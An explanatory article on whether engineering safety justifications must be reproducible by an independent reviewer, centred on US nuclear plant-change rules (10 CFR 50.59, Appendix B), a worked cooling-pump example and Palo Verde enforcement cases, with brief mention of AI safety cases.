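# Whether safety justifications must be reproducible by an independent reviewer, in engineering and AI deployment

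## What it means to reproduce a safety justification

A safety justification is a written explanation of why a design, a change to a design or a deployment is safe enough to go ahead. Engineers write them for reactors, aircraft, bridges and chemical plants, and AI companies have recently begun to write them for AI models. A paragraph may be enough to justify replacing a valve with a near-identical one, while the justification for a whole nuclear power station fills a hierarchy of reports, supported by calculations, test results and training records.

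The most formal kind of safety justification is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, the UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Healthcare, high-rise building and the car industry have since adopted them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to AI. It describes a safety case as a "structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe", for companies and regulators to use when they decide whether to train or deploy a system.

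A safety justification differs from a file of facts because it includes reasoning. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case by its argument that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, so a collection of useful information or a checklist of good practices does not qualify. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) divides the reasoning into claims, arguments and evidence. ONR's 2026 guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, gives as one example the claim that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to radioactive release in normal operation and in anticipated faults. The evidence might be calculations, experiments or operating experience, and the argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. Reproducing a justification means reasoning from the evidence to the claim without the author's help.

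### Who writes it, who reads it and what depends on it

The organisation that creates the risk usually writes the justification. In UK nuclear regulation, this organisation is called the "dutyholder". According to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the dutyholder writes and owns its safety case. It may hire consultants for the work, but it remains legally responsible. ONR now also expects dutyholders to disclose where they have used AI to draft text, compile arguments or carry out safety analysis. For AI models, the developer takes the dutyholder's place. It produces the safety case and shares it with the people who decide, and a regulator may both review the case and make the decision.

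Operators and maintenance staff read a safety justification to learn what limits to keep to, managers rely on it when they make decisions, and engineers go back to it when they want to change something. It is also read by the independent reviewer, a qualified person who did not do the work and does not answer to those who did. Many ordinary checks do not meet that definition. Under *Technical Reviews*, an engineering site's procedure, a peer who was not directly involved in preparing the document normally does the design check, but that peer may well have the same manager as its author.

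These readers need different levels of detail, because someone who has run a plant for ten years can fill gaps that would stop an outsider. ONR puts the dutyholder first, as the safety case's owner and main user, but asks that the document also allow for independent review. Its 2026 reset gives the dutyholder's needs even more weight. ONR wants safety cases to be practical documents that help people run a site safely, and it objects to ones that dutyholders produce mainly to satisfy regulatory process. How much an author should write for an outsider is therefore still an open policy question, even in the industry with the longest experience of safety cases.

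In every case, what the document shows determines whether the organisation can go ahead with the change, has to ask a regulator first, or has to redesign or abandon it.

### Screening questions and full assessments

Organisations make far too many small changes to analyse each one in depth, so they sort them first. A screening question is a short question, usually with a yes-or-no answer, that decides whether a change needs a fuller assessment or outside approval. Typical examples from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), the US nuclear industry's guidance on plant changes, are whether a change makes a safety function less reliable, reduces redundancy, or turns an automatic feature into a manual one. If the answers are all no, the change "screens out" and the engineers can skip the longer evaluation. (The US rule behind this guidance may itself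 change. The regulator has proposed to make it more flexible, as the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* describes.)

A full assessment covers what could go wrong with a change, how likely that is, what would follow, and what prevents it. People easily confuse this with deciding whether the change needs the regulator's approval, because both end in a short answer about safety. The Nuclear Energy Institute warns that the US rule sets a threshold for regulatory review and is "not the final determination of safety". A change may need approval even if it makes the plant safer overall, and the plant's owner must still ensure that changes not needing approval are safe.

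Suppose a plant has a pump that draws cooling water from a tank. The manufacturer has stopped making that pump, and an engineer proposes a different model. This engineer is the originator, the person who made the analysis under review. The plant's safety analysis assumes a flow of 200 litres per second, and the new pump delivers 210. The new pump also needs more pressure at its inlet. If the pressure there is too low, vapour bubbles form in the water and collapse against the blades, which reduces the flow and damages the pump (cavitation). Expressed as a height of water, the minimum pressure is 4 metres for the old pump and 5 metres for the new one. With the tank at its lowest permitted level and the water at its hottest, 5.2 metres are available.

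The screening question is whether the new pump could adversely affect the cooling function. An originator who considers only flow would answer no, because the flow has increased. An originator who also checks the inlet would see that the margin there has shrunk from 1.2 metres to 0.2, and would send the change on for a full assessment. That assessment would cover the inlet pressure in detail, as well as matters such as the load on the emergency power supply and whether the new pump would survive an earthquake. If the new pump had matched the old one in every respect that matters, a short comparison would have been enough. The Nuclear Energy Institute accepts such comparisons as a basis for screening out a change, and one of its examples is replacement bolts that have fewer threads and are made of a different material but are equally strong.

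### Three strengths of the requirement

"Reproducible" can mean several things, and the demands on the author and the reviewer differ a lot between them.

The weakest demand is that a justification be checkable, meaning that a reviewer can follow each step from the inputs to the conclusion. A procedure at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL), a US fusion laboratory, requires engineers to record purpose, methods, assumptions, design inputs, references and units in enough detail that a technically qualified person can verify the results "without recourse to the originator". In the pump example, the note would give the tank level, the water temperature, the pressure lost in the pipe and the calculation that gives 5.2 metres. The originator has to spend time writing down things that seem obvious to them.

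A justification is reproducible from the record if a reviewer would draw the same conclusion from the written record alone, which is close to the US nuclear wording about "another knowledgeable reviewer". This requires more than checkable steps. Suppose the note sets out the whole calculation, compares 5.2 metres with 5, and ends with the word "acceptable". A reviewer can confirm every number and still think that 0.2 metres is too thin a margin. "Acceptable" is an engineering judgement, a conclusion that the originator drew from experience and knowledge rather than from a calculation or test. For the reviewer to reach the same conclusion, the note has to give the grounds for that judgement, for example that the figure for pipe losses is a measured worst case and that the manufacturer has run the pump at 4.6 metres without losing flow. This again means more writing, and it is harder to write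 because experienced engineers often find it difficult to say why they are confident.

The most demanding version requires someone to have reached the same conclusion through their own independent analysis. The Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) defines such a process for bridges and other structures, called *Independent Analysis*. A licensed engineer works without the original design calculations, uses different software where it is available, and produces a report with a separate set of calculations. The original designer then compares the two sets, documents the comparison and resolves any issues. This takes roughly twice the work of a single analysis, plus the time to reconcile the results, and TxDOT reserves it for "complex or exotic" structures.

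In practice, the line between checking an analysis and repeating it independently is not always clear. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, another US research laboratory, lists three methods for verifying a design: checking the documents, making an alternate calculation, and running a qualification test. It defines an alternate calculation as a separate calculation that verifies the original results, which leaves open whether the second engineer may look at the first engineer's work. An engineer who has seen the first result may stop looking for mistakes once their own result matches it. Also, if both engineers take a wrong input from the same source, both calculations will contain the error.

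The most demanding version does not always include the other two either. Two engineers can agree that the pump is suitable even if the originator's note is only one line long. The plant then has good reason to trust the conclusion, but the next person to read the note will not learn why the pump is suitable.

### A right conclusion and a supported one

A reviewer can judge separately whether a justification's conclusion is right, such as that a pump will work when the plant needs it, and whether the record supports that conclusion. The conclusion may be right even if the record doesn't support it, or wrong even if the record does.

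| | The record supports the conclusion | The record does not support the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **The conclusion is right** | The pump has enough inlet pressure, and the note contains the figures and reasons that show it. | The pump has enough inlet pressure, but the note contains only the engineer's assurance. |
| **The conclusion is wrong** | The note reasons correctly from a drawing that puts the lowest tank level half a metre too high. Only 4.7 metres are really available, and the pump will cavitate. | The pump will cavitate, and the note contains only the engineer's assurance. |

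A reviewer who has only the document can tell which column a justification belongs in, but often can't tell which row. The two notes in the right-hand column, for example, are identical. To find the row, the reviewer needs something from outside the record, such as a test, a visit to the tank or an analysis based on freshly gathered inputs.

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, described a real case that probably belongs at the top right. At a plant whose owner was applying for a licence, the settings that protected emergency water pumps against cavitation came from an informal handwritten sketch, which left out factors that would affect them. Engineers later made a documented calculation to verify that the settings met the system's design requirements. If the calculation confirmed the settings, they had been right from the start, but a reviewer of the sketch would still have had no good grounds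 for accepting them. Rejecting an unsupported justification will sometimes delay a sound change. A regulator that accepts such delays does so because it cannot tell which changes are sound by reading unsupported justifications.

The bottom-left cell is more troubling for anyone who relies on reproducibility, because every competent reader of that note will reach the same wrong conclusion. This seems to be why ONR treats accuracy and evidence as separate qualities of a safety case. It lists among the symptoms of an inaccurate case differences between the design and the plant as built, poor control of past modifications, and authors who lack knowledge of the facility. Agreement between reviewers is good evidence that the reasoning is clear, but much weaker evidence that the inputs are accurate.

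### The question at issue

There are three main views on whether anyone should act on a safety justification that an independent reviewer cannot reproduce and, if reproducibility is required, how strict the requirement should be.

The strictest view is that a justification must always be reproducible, at least from the written record, because equipment outlasts the people who approved it. The engineer who chose a cooling pump may retire long before anyone next alters the system, and whoever alters it will have to work from the written justification. A reproducible record also protects the reviewer's independence, since a reviewer who has to ask the originator what a step means will hear the originator's opinion of it too. The objection is that this standard is expensive to meet and tends to produce long documents, because authors must satisfy a stranger on every point, and the people who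 run the plant may stop reading them.

Most engineering bodies therefore ask for reproducibility in proportion to the stakes. The Nuclear Energy Institute accepts a conclusion with references to supporting documents for very simple changes, but wants fuller reasons as safety significance and complexity rise. ONR expects arguments and evidence to match the risk, or the hazard where the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain. Otherwise, an author who did not understand a risk could use a low estimate of it to excuse a thin record. The weakness of proportionality is that someone has to judge the stakes before the detailed work exists. If the engineer in the example decides that the pump is a routine replacement, nobody examines the inlet pressure, and only a brief screening note records that decision.

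On a third view, reproducibility is the wrong goal because reviewers should try to show that the system is unsafe. A reader who follows a one-sided argument will reach the same conclusion as its author. *Safety cases for frontier AI* cites critics who say that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance, since an adequate one is very hard to write or review. This objection is a good reason not to treat agreement as proof, but a weaker reason to stop requiring that justifications be checkable. A reviewer looking for ways the pump might fail will want to know which failures the originator considered and why the originator dismissed them.

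## The US nuclear rules on plant changes and design calculations

When a company that runs a US nuclear plant changes something there, it must write down its reasons under two separate rules. 10 CFR 50.59 (section 50.59 in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations) covers the decision to go ahead without first asking the NRC. Appendix B to Part 50 of the same title covers the design work behind the change, including the calculations. For each rule, industry documents describe what a second engineer should be able to do with the written record, and the two descriptions set different tests even though they sound alike.

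### Approval and safety

The NRC licenses a plant using a set of documents and analyses called the licensing basis. The central document is the final safety analysis report, which describes the plant's equipment and procedures, analyses the accidents the plant has to withstand, and sets out the methods used in those analyses. Over decades of operation, the company that holds the licence (the licensee) will want to depart from what the report describes many times.

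A licensee may make a change on its own authority if the change does not require an amendment to the technical specifications, which are operating limits in the licence itself, and does not meet any of eight criteria. The current rule, *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), applies in the same way to procedures and to tests that the safety analysis report does not describe. Licensees have used the rule for work as large as replacing the steam generators at San Onofre in California.

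The eight criteria determine who has to approve a change, not whether it is safe. The Nuclear Energy Institute expects the licensee to establish safety through ordinary engineering evaluation before applying 50.59. Even a well-reasoned evaluation that answers "no" to all eight criteria therefore shows only that the licensee may proceed without NRC approval. A reader who wants to know why the change is safe has to consult the engineering documents behind it.

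### Applicability and screening

The licensee's engineers first check that 50.59 is the right rule. It does not apply where a more specific regulation does, such as those governing changes to quality assurance, security and emergency planning programmes. Maintenance also has its own regulation. NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments*, draft guidance for inspectors from 2000, distinguishes maintenance from a change by whether the plant returns to the same configuration afterwards. Temporary alterations that support maintenance also count as maintenance, unless the licensee expects them to stay in place for more than 90 days with the reactor at power.

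Screening comes next. The rule defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, the way operators perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that the equipment will do its job. In practice, the engineer looks for adverse effects, which under the NRC draft guidance include anything that reduces the capability, performance, qualification or reliability of equipment. A change with no effects or only beneficial ones screens out, while one with mixed effects needs an evaluation. The replacement cooling pump in the earlier example has mixed effects because it delivers more water but leaves less margin against cavitation.

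Some effects of a plant change are indirect. For example, a new component might heat a room where another component has to work. The NRC warns in its draft that an engineer who screens a change only by searching the safety analysis report for particular words could miss such effects.

One of the Nuclear Energy Institute's examples shows how narrow a screening can be. An oil-level sensor on a reactor coolant pump fails while the reactor is running and sets off a continuous alarm, which masks the signal from a second sensor on the same circuit. The engineers propose to disconnect the failed sensor so that the alarm works again for the second. They screen only the disconnection, not the failure. If the disconnection affects no other equipment described in the safety analysis report, it screens out.

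### The eight criteria

A change that does not screen out goes to a full evaluation. The licensee must obtain a licence amendment before making the change if it would do any of the following:

1. increase the frequency of an accident already analysed in the safety analysis report by more than a minimal amount;
2. increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction by more than a minimal amount;
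3. increase the consequences of an analysed accident by more than a minimal amount;
4. increase the consequences of an equipment malfunction by more than a minimal amount;
5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report does not cover;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a result that the report does not cover;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, which are the fuel cladding, the reactor coolant system and the containment;
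8. depart from a method of evaluation that the report describes and that supports the plant's design bases or safety analyses.

"Consequences" here means radiation dose, and the NRC's draft defines a "minimal" increase in dose numerically. The dose may rise by at most a tenth of the gap between the old dose and the regulatory limit. It must also stay within the value for that type of accident in the Standard Review Plan, the NRC's manual for reviewing safety analyses. Suppose the limit is 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the existing analysis predicts 15. The gap is 10, so the licensee may go up to 16 without approval if the Standard Review Plan allows it. The next change starts from 16. Under this formula, ten successive changes could use up about 65% of the original margin, although the Standard Review Plan value might stop them sooner.

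Any competent reviewer can repeat that sum. The criteria on frequency and likelihood are harder to reproduce, because the draft gives no formula for them. For accident frequency, the threshold is a discernible increase attributable to the change. For malfunctions, it is some reason to conclude that the likelihood has gone up, and the licensee does not have to prove that an increase could not happen. An engineer's "no" therefore often means that they looked for a reason and found none. A reviewer can assess that answer only by knowing where the engineer looked, so it matters in practice that the Nuclear Energy Institute guideline requires evaluators to clearly state the items they considered.

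The licensee also has to satisfy each criterion separately. A change that makes an accident more likely but less harmful still needs approval, because under the NRC draft a reduction in consequences cannot offset an increase in likelihood. A licensee also cannot bundle an unrelated improvement with a change that would need approval on its own. Linked changes count as one only if functional reasons prevent the licensee from separating them.

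### Outcomes and records

An evaluation concludes either that the licensee may go ahead or that it needs the NRC's approval. If it needs approval, the licensee can cancel the change, redesign it so that it meets none of the criteria, or apply for a licence amendment. The choice can be bad for safety as well as expensive. The criteria in force before 1999 were stricter, and the Nuclear Energy Institute reports that licensees withdrew some beneficial changes when they found that these would need a licence amendment.

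A licensee can start work on a change while its amendment application is pending, because the change counts as implemented only when the equipment enters service. The guideline describes a plant that wanted to replace part of a safety system and use a diesel-driven pump instead of a motor-driven one, but did not have time to get approval before construction. Most of the new equipment stood in a separate building, so the engineers screened the construction and early testing as a separate activity and found that it did not affect the existing plant as described in its safety analysis report. They made the final connections after receiving the amendment.

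For changes made without NRC approval, the rule requires a written evaluation that "provides the bases for the determination" that no licence amendment was necessary. The licensee must keep records of plant changes until the licence ends, and of procedure changes and tests for five years. At least every 24 months, it must also send the NRC a brief description of each change and a summary of its evaluation. The NRC may therefore first learn of a change from a summary sent long after the licensee made it.

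Changes that screened out do not appear in that report. The Nuclear Energy Institute tells licensees to document the basis for each decision to screen a change out and keep that documentation, but it is not part of the record that 50.59 requires, so the rule's retention periods do not cover it. *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59*, a report by the NRC's Inspector General, says licensee staff must support and document the decision in proportion to the change's safety significance. An engineer who wrongly screens a change out may therefore leave only a short note.

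### The reasons behind each yes or no

Section 5 of NEI 96-07, a Nuclear Energy Institute guideline, covers what a written evaluation should contain. The answer to each criterion may be "yes", "no" or "not applicable", but it must come with an explanation. The explanation should be complete enough that "another knowledgeable reviewer could draw the same conclusion". The guideline rejects bare conclusions. It also rejects answers that only restate the criterion in the negative, which give the reviewer no reasoning to assess.

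For the replacement pump, the criterion on equipment malfunctions is the hardest to answer. An adequate answer would give the reasons for accepting the smaller margin at the inlet, such as the manufacturer's test at a lower pressure, and conclude from them that the change increases the likelihood of a malfunction no more than minimally. A second engineer might still disagree, but would know which fact or inference to dispute.

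For very simple changes, the guideline requires only a conclusion with references. In any evaluation, the engineer can also combine the answers to several criteria or refer to another part of the document.

Answers that rest on engineering judgement need more documentation. According to the guideline, evaluators often rely on experience and engineering knowledge instead of models or experimental data, so they should record both the basis for the judgement and the logic leading from it to the answer. The guideline emphasizes this for areas with no agreed method, such as software reliability, and for commercial-grade hardware and software whose design process is not fully documented. Software reliability is difficult to assess because software fails from design mistakes, not wear. Identical software in two redundant systems can fail in both at once, so the failure records that engineers use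 for valves and motors are a poor guide.

Later experience suggests that a general instruction to document judgement was not enough for software. In *Request for Review and Endorsement of NEI 23-03*, Lane (2023) submitted to the NRC an industry guideline on digital changes at research reactors and similar facilities, and its introduction describes the earlier experience at nuclear plants. The industry had published a guideline on digital upgrades in 2002, but licensees did not apply its advice on 50.59 consistently or thoroughly, which concerned the NRC. In 2018 the NRC issued a supplement on how to prepare and document a "qualitative assessment" of the likelihood that a digital system will fail. The guideline that Lane submitted divides such an assessment into three subjects: the attributes of the design, the quality of the design process, and operating experience. The assessment still depends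 on judgement, but having the same list of things to judge makes it easier to find where two engineers disagree.

### How much authority the wording has

The "another knowledgeable reviewer" test comes from the final draft of NEI 96-07, which the Nuclear Energy Institute sent to the NRC on 22 February 2000. The rule itself requires only that the evaluation give the bases for the decision. According to the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.187, the agency then published a draft guide that endorsed the text with clarifications, and the institute revised the text again to address issues raised by NRC staff. The regulatory guide endorses the version dated November 2000. (The Commission's approval memo, Vietti-Cook (2000), in *Staff Requirements*, dates that version 22 September.) The exact words that the NRC endorsed are in the issued version, which may differ from the February draft.

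Endorsement means the NRC accepts the guideline's methods as a way to comply with the rule. The wording still leaves a licensee some room, because explanations "should" be complete and evaluators should record their judgement "to the extent practicable". The test also concerns only what another reviewer could conclude, and does not require anyone to try. Other rules do provide for some actual review. The NRC draft notes that most plants' technical specifications require an onsite group to review changes that affect safety, and NRC inspectors have a procedure for examining 50.59 evaluations. The onsite group works for the licensee, so it is not independent in the sense used here.

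A shared understanding of the criteria matters as much as the quality of the record. Many licensees built their programmes on NSAC-125, an earlier guideline that the industry published in 1989. NRC (1997) found its process generally sound, but the staff could not endorse the guideline because some of its advice did not match the rule's language, for example on increases in the probability of accidents. The staff concluded that they and the licensees were interpreting unclear parts of the rule differently. An NRC engineer could therefore follow every step of a licensee's evaluation, agree with all the facts in it, and still answer "yes" where the licensee had answered "no". The 1999 revision of the rule addressed this by adding definitions and clearer criteria, which more explanation in individual evaluations could not have replaced.

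### A lower pressure that needs approval

One of the guideline's examples involves the containment, the sealed structure that holds in radioactive material if the reactor's other barriers fail. Its design limit is 50 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). For the worst accident the plant's design must cover, the existing calculation shows pressure peaking at 45 psig within two minutes. The licensee then revises the calculation method, which lowers the calculated peak to 40 psig.

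The Nuclear Energy Institute concludes that the licensee needs the NRC's approval, even though the limit has not changed and the predicted pressure is further below it than before. Under the rule's criterion on methods of evaluation, a licensee may alter an element of a method in the safety analysis report without that approval only if the results are "conservative or essentially the same". A conservative result here would be a higher pressure, since that makes the plant look closer to its limit. By the same reasoning, the licensee could have adopted a revised method that gave 47 psig without that approval.

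The concern is that the new method doubles the calculated margin to the limit, from 5 psi to 10, although nothing in the plant has changed. A later change that raised the pressure by 6 psi would exceed the limit under the old method but stay within it under the new one. The NRC's proposed rule of July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, describes how the agency's staff viewed this problem in 1997. They considered it invalid to base a 50.59 decision on comparing results from two different methods. The licensee should apply one valid method, such as one the NRC has already approved, to the plant both before and after the change.

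The licensee can use the result of 40 psig without further approval if it replaces its method with one that the NRC has approved for the purpose and meets all of that method's terms and conditions. This requirement prevents a licensee from adopting only the favourable part of a method. In another of the guideline's examples, a licensee assumes that piping damps earthquake vibration more strongly than its old analysis allowed, which reduces the calculated stresses. The licensee needs approval to change that assumption alone, but not if the NRC has approved a method that permits the same damping value together with certain other assumptions and the licensee adopts the complete set.

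Reproducing the calculations does little to settle such a case. A second engineer with the full record could get 45 psig by the old method and 40 by the new one, and find no mistake in either calculation. The remaining question is whether the new method deserves the trust that the NRC placed in the old one. Under the rule, the NRC must decide that, unless it has already done so.

### The separate duty on design calculations

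Appendix B contains the quality assurance requirements for nuclear plants. It applies during design and construction, and alongside 50.59 once the plant has an operating licence. A change to equipment covered by Appendix B must therefore meet the appendix's design requirements even if it screened out under 50.59 and needed no evaluation there. Because those requirements cover the engineering calculation, they partly make up for the limited record of screened-out changes.

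Criterion III, on design control, requires people other than the original designers to verify or check the design. These checkers may belong to the same organisation as the designers, so the criterion does not make them independent of the management that wants the work finished.

ANSI N45.2.11, an American standard from the 1970s, covers design work for nuclear plants. NQA-1, a broader American quality assurance standard, later took over its content. Both call for analyses detailed enough that a technically qualified person can understand them and verify the results without recourse to the originator. PPPL's procedure for its fusion engineers uses almost the same words.

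This tests whether a calculation can be checked. The guideline for 50.59 sets a further test, which is whether a justification can be reproduced from the record. In the pump example, the verifier under Appendix B could sign the inlet-pressure calculation without judging whether the remaining margin raises the likelihood of a malfunction more than minimally. The 50.59 evaluator must make that judgment and support it with a different kind of reason.

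The two duties also differ in whether a second person has to read the result. Criterion III requires at least one other person to look at the design. The guideline for 50.59 calls for fuller reasons, but as written, an evaluation would satisfy it if another engineer could have agreed with it, even if no other engineer ever saw it. Neither duty requires a second engineer to redo the analysis from the beginning.

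Lane points out that Appendix B does not apply to research reactors and other non-power facilities, although 50.59 does. Operators of those facilities rely on their technical specifications and on separate guidance for quality assurance.

### Later guidance and the 2026 proposals

The eight criteria, the written evaluation and the 24-month report in 50.59 have stayed in substance the same since 1999, although the NRC has amended the rule since then, most recently in 2024. The copy of the rule in NEI 96-07 does not include the 2001 and 2007 amendments, according to a later NRC regulatory guide. Part 53, the NRC's new framework for commercial nuclear plants, similarly requires a written evaluation giving the bases for the decision, according to the text reproduced on the website CustomsMobile. For certain advanced reactors, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Technology Inclusive Risk Informed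 Change Evaluation (TIRICE)* (2024) offers a replacement for the 50.59 criteria that relies more on calculated risk. A plant could use it through a licence condition and an exemption from the existing rule.

The July 2026 proposals would change more. One would let a licensee meet the criteria on accident frequency and equipment malfunctions by using a probabilistic risk assessment to show that any increase is no more than minimal. Such an assessment is a model that combines the likelihoods of many possible failures to estimate how often serious accidents would occur. For existing plants, the relevant results are core damage frequency and large early release frequency, which is how often accidents would release a lot of radioactive material early on. The NRC would require a model that fully covers the change and that the agency has already found acceptable in an earlier application. The change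 would also have to preserve safety margins and defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection. The other six criteria would stay, and licensees could still rely on qualitative assessment and engineering judgement if they preferred.

This option would give reviewers a number in place of some statements of the form "no reason to expect an increase." But the number is only as reproducible as the model, and a reviewer would need access to the model and its data to check it.

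A second proposal would change the outcome of the containment example. Licensees could set up a programme of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Verification tests whether a computer code solves its equations correctly, validation compares its results with measurements, and uncertainty quantification estimates how far the results might be off. If the NRC had approved the programme for the containment calculation, and the revised method met the programme's credibility criteria, the licensee could adopt the lower figure of 40 psig without asking the NRC. The NRC would review how a company decides whether to trust its models instead of reviewing each model.

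The NRC argues that computing has improved enormously since 1999 and that the present rule discourages licensees from adopting more accurate methods, since each one can require an amendment. It points to the US Food and Drug Administration, which has issued guidance on assessing the credibility of models, and to similar work in aviation. The argument is reasonable, because an old method can be wrong as well as conservative. But the proposal also removes a check that an outside body now makes before a plant relies on a less conservative result. Confidence in the new method would then depend more on the licensee's written record of why it trusts that method.

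The same package would add Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B for applicants who meet certain conditions. It would grade quality assurance requirements by how much each item contributes to safety and risk.

None of this was in force by early October 2026. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters in July he was aiming for the Commission to review a final rule around the end of the year or early in 2027. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* covers a different rule, on reusing data from government reactor projects, which the agency called its first major change to reactor regulations under the 2025 executive order behind these reforms. FedScoop also reports that NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the agency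 was losing its most senior and experienced staff and would replace them with interns and fellows. The NRC will need knowledgeable staff to review evaluations written for "another knowledgeable reviewer."

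## Why an answer that only restates the question fails

The Nuclear Energy Institute tells evaluators to avoid restatements but does not explain in detail why. The reasons are easiest to see by comparing different answers to the same question.

### Three answers about one pump

Suppose three engineers apply the 50.59 criterion on equipment malfunctions to the replacement cooling pump. They have to say whether the change would increase the likelihood of a malfunction by more than a minimal amount, and all three answer "no".

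- The restatement: "No. The replacement pump does not increase the likelihood of a malfunction by more than a minimal amount."
- The conclusion with a reference: "No. See the inlet-pressure calculation for the replacement pump."
- The full explanation: "No. The pump needs 5 metres of pressure at its inlet, and 5.2 are available with the tank at its lowest permitted level and the water at its hottest. The old pump had a margin of 1.2 metres. The smaller margin is acceptable because the figure for pipe losses is a measured worst case and the manufacturer has run this pump at 4.6 metres without losing flow. 'More than minimal' here means any identifiable reason to expect more failures. The load on the emergency power supply and the pump's earthquake rating are also within existing limits."

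A reviewer learns only the originator's verdict from the restatement. To form their own view of the pump, they would have to find the drawings and redo the analysis, or ask the originator.

The reference saves the reviewer much of that work because they can check the calculation itself. If the calculation also gives grounds for accepting the smaller margin, the one-line answer may be adequate.

The explanation gives the reviewer reasoning to challenge. They could ask the manufacturer how long the test at 4.6 metres lasted, or point out that testing a new pump in clean water provides little evidence about a worn one. The reviewer might answer "yes", but both engineers would know that they disagreed about the test.

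### The evidence in a restatement

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the new odds, so evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the claim "no more than a minimal increase" is true for nine in ten pump replacements, which makes the odds 9 to 1. Engineers answer "no" in 90% of the cases where the claim is true, and wrongly answer "no" in 30% of the cases where it is false. A "no" is therefore three times as likely when the claim is true, so a bare "no" raises the odds to 27 to 1.

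The reviewer then reads the restatement. Any engineer who has answered "no" can write that sentence, whether or not the claim is true. The sentence is equally probable in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 27 to 1.

Now suppose the originator cites the manufacturer's test. Among pumps that received a "no", such a test result exists for 60% of those for which the claim is true and 5% of those for which it is false. The result therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 12, to 324 to 1. A reviewer who accepts the restatement will be wrong about once in 28 cases, while one who has confirmed the test result will be wrong about once in 325.

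A restatement therefore has a little value, to the extent that the originator is competent and honest. But a reviewer who relies on it is trusting the originator, whose work the review is supposed to check. A "no" is also weaker evidence when a "yes" would be expensive. If pressure to avoid an application led engineers to answer "no" in 80% of cases where the claim is false, the ratio for a bare "no" would fall from 3 to about 1.1.

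### Thresholds, inputs and omissions

A restatement also hides how the originator read the question. One engineer may take "more than minimal" to mean any reason to expect more failures, and another a rise that would show up in the plant's failure records. The loss of a metre of margin could justify a "yes" on the first reading and a "no" on the second. If an engineer answers "no" with only a restatement, a reviewer who disagrees can't tell whether they disagree about the pump or about what "more than minimal" means.

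Leaving out the inputs causes trouble when one of them changes. Suppose that five years later, the plant wants to allow hotter water in the tank, which would reduce the available inlet pressure to 4.9 metres. An engineer who searches the old records for the water temperature will find the full explanation and see that its answer no longer holds, but will miss the restatement because it doesn't mention temperature.

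Omissions are the hardest problem because a reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. The full explanation lists inlet pressure, power supply and earthquakes, so a reviewer who knows pumps might notice that vibration is missing. The list does not prove that the originator examined each item well, but the restatement reads the same whether the originator studied the inlet pressure and accepted it or considered only the flow.

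### Missing evaluations at Palo Verde

NRC inspectors have repeatedly found plant changes with no written basis. Several cases come from Palo Verde, a three-unit plant in Arizona operated by the Arizona Public Service Company.

The most serious violation began in 1992, when the company changed its procedures so that workers drained a section of pipe and left it empty. After a leak, water collects in the containment sump, and this pipe carries it to emergency pumps that recirculate it to keep the reactor cool. NRC's *Final Significance Determination for a Yellow Finding and Notice of Violation* (2005) reported that the company had neither written a safety evaluation nor obtained the agency's approval. It also reported that the company discovered the problem in July 2004, by which time the pipes at all three units were empty.

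Air in a suction pipe can stop a pump from delivering water. In its enforcement letter *EA-05-051*, the NRC concluded that the change had increased the probability of a malfunction because it could have affected two sets of emergency pumps. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Empty Pipe Dreams at Palo Verde*, the plant's operations staff decided after the discovery that the pumps could still do their job if operators opened a valve by hand during an accident, which would refill most of the drained pipe. Workers started to refill the pipes on 1 August.

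The company contested the violation of 50.59. It pointed to what the safety analysis report said about pressure surges and the pumps' inlet pressure, and to what plant staff had known about the pipe's design requirements. The NRC replied that none of this changed its conclusion. A written evaluation from 1992 would have shown whether anyone had considered these effects then. The NRC treated the condition of the piping as a separate finding and rated it Yellow, the second most serious of four levels.

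Three other findings at Palo Verde had milder outcomes:

- In 1997, inspectors found that the company had deleted a procedure for keeping the plant's cooling ponds working more than 26 days after a loss-of-coolant accident. The safety analysis report required this procedure, and the company had not done a 50.59 evaluation before deleting it. The company's own review had already caught the mistake, and the NRC recorded a violation without issuing a formal citation.
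- The inspection that followed the 2004 discovery produced a second 50.59 finding, which the company describes in its *Response to 10 CFR 50.59 Findings in NRC Special Inspection Report*. One of its three examples was a missing written evaluation for suction piping that contained a void of 10 to 20 cubic feet. The NRC rated this finding Green, the lowest level, and again issued no citation.
- In November 2020, NRC (2020) announced an order recording corrective programmes that the company had agreed to. One of the two apparent violations behind it was the lack of a written evaluation for a change to the plant's dry storage system for spent fuel. Such changes fall under a sister rule, 10 CFR 72.48, which has the same criteria as 50.59.

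These cases all come from one plant, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. They are also only indirect evidence about restatements, because the evaluation was missing. But an inspector can more easily notice a missing evaluation than one that only restates the questions. If engineers had filled in a form with eight restatements in 1992, the pipes would still have been dry, and an inspector checking whether an evaluation existed would have found one.

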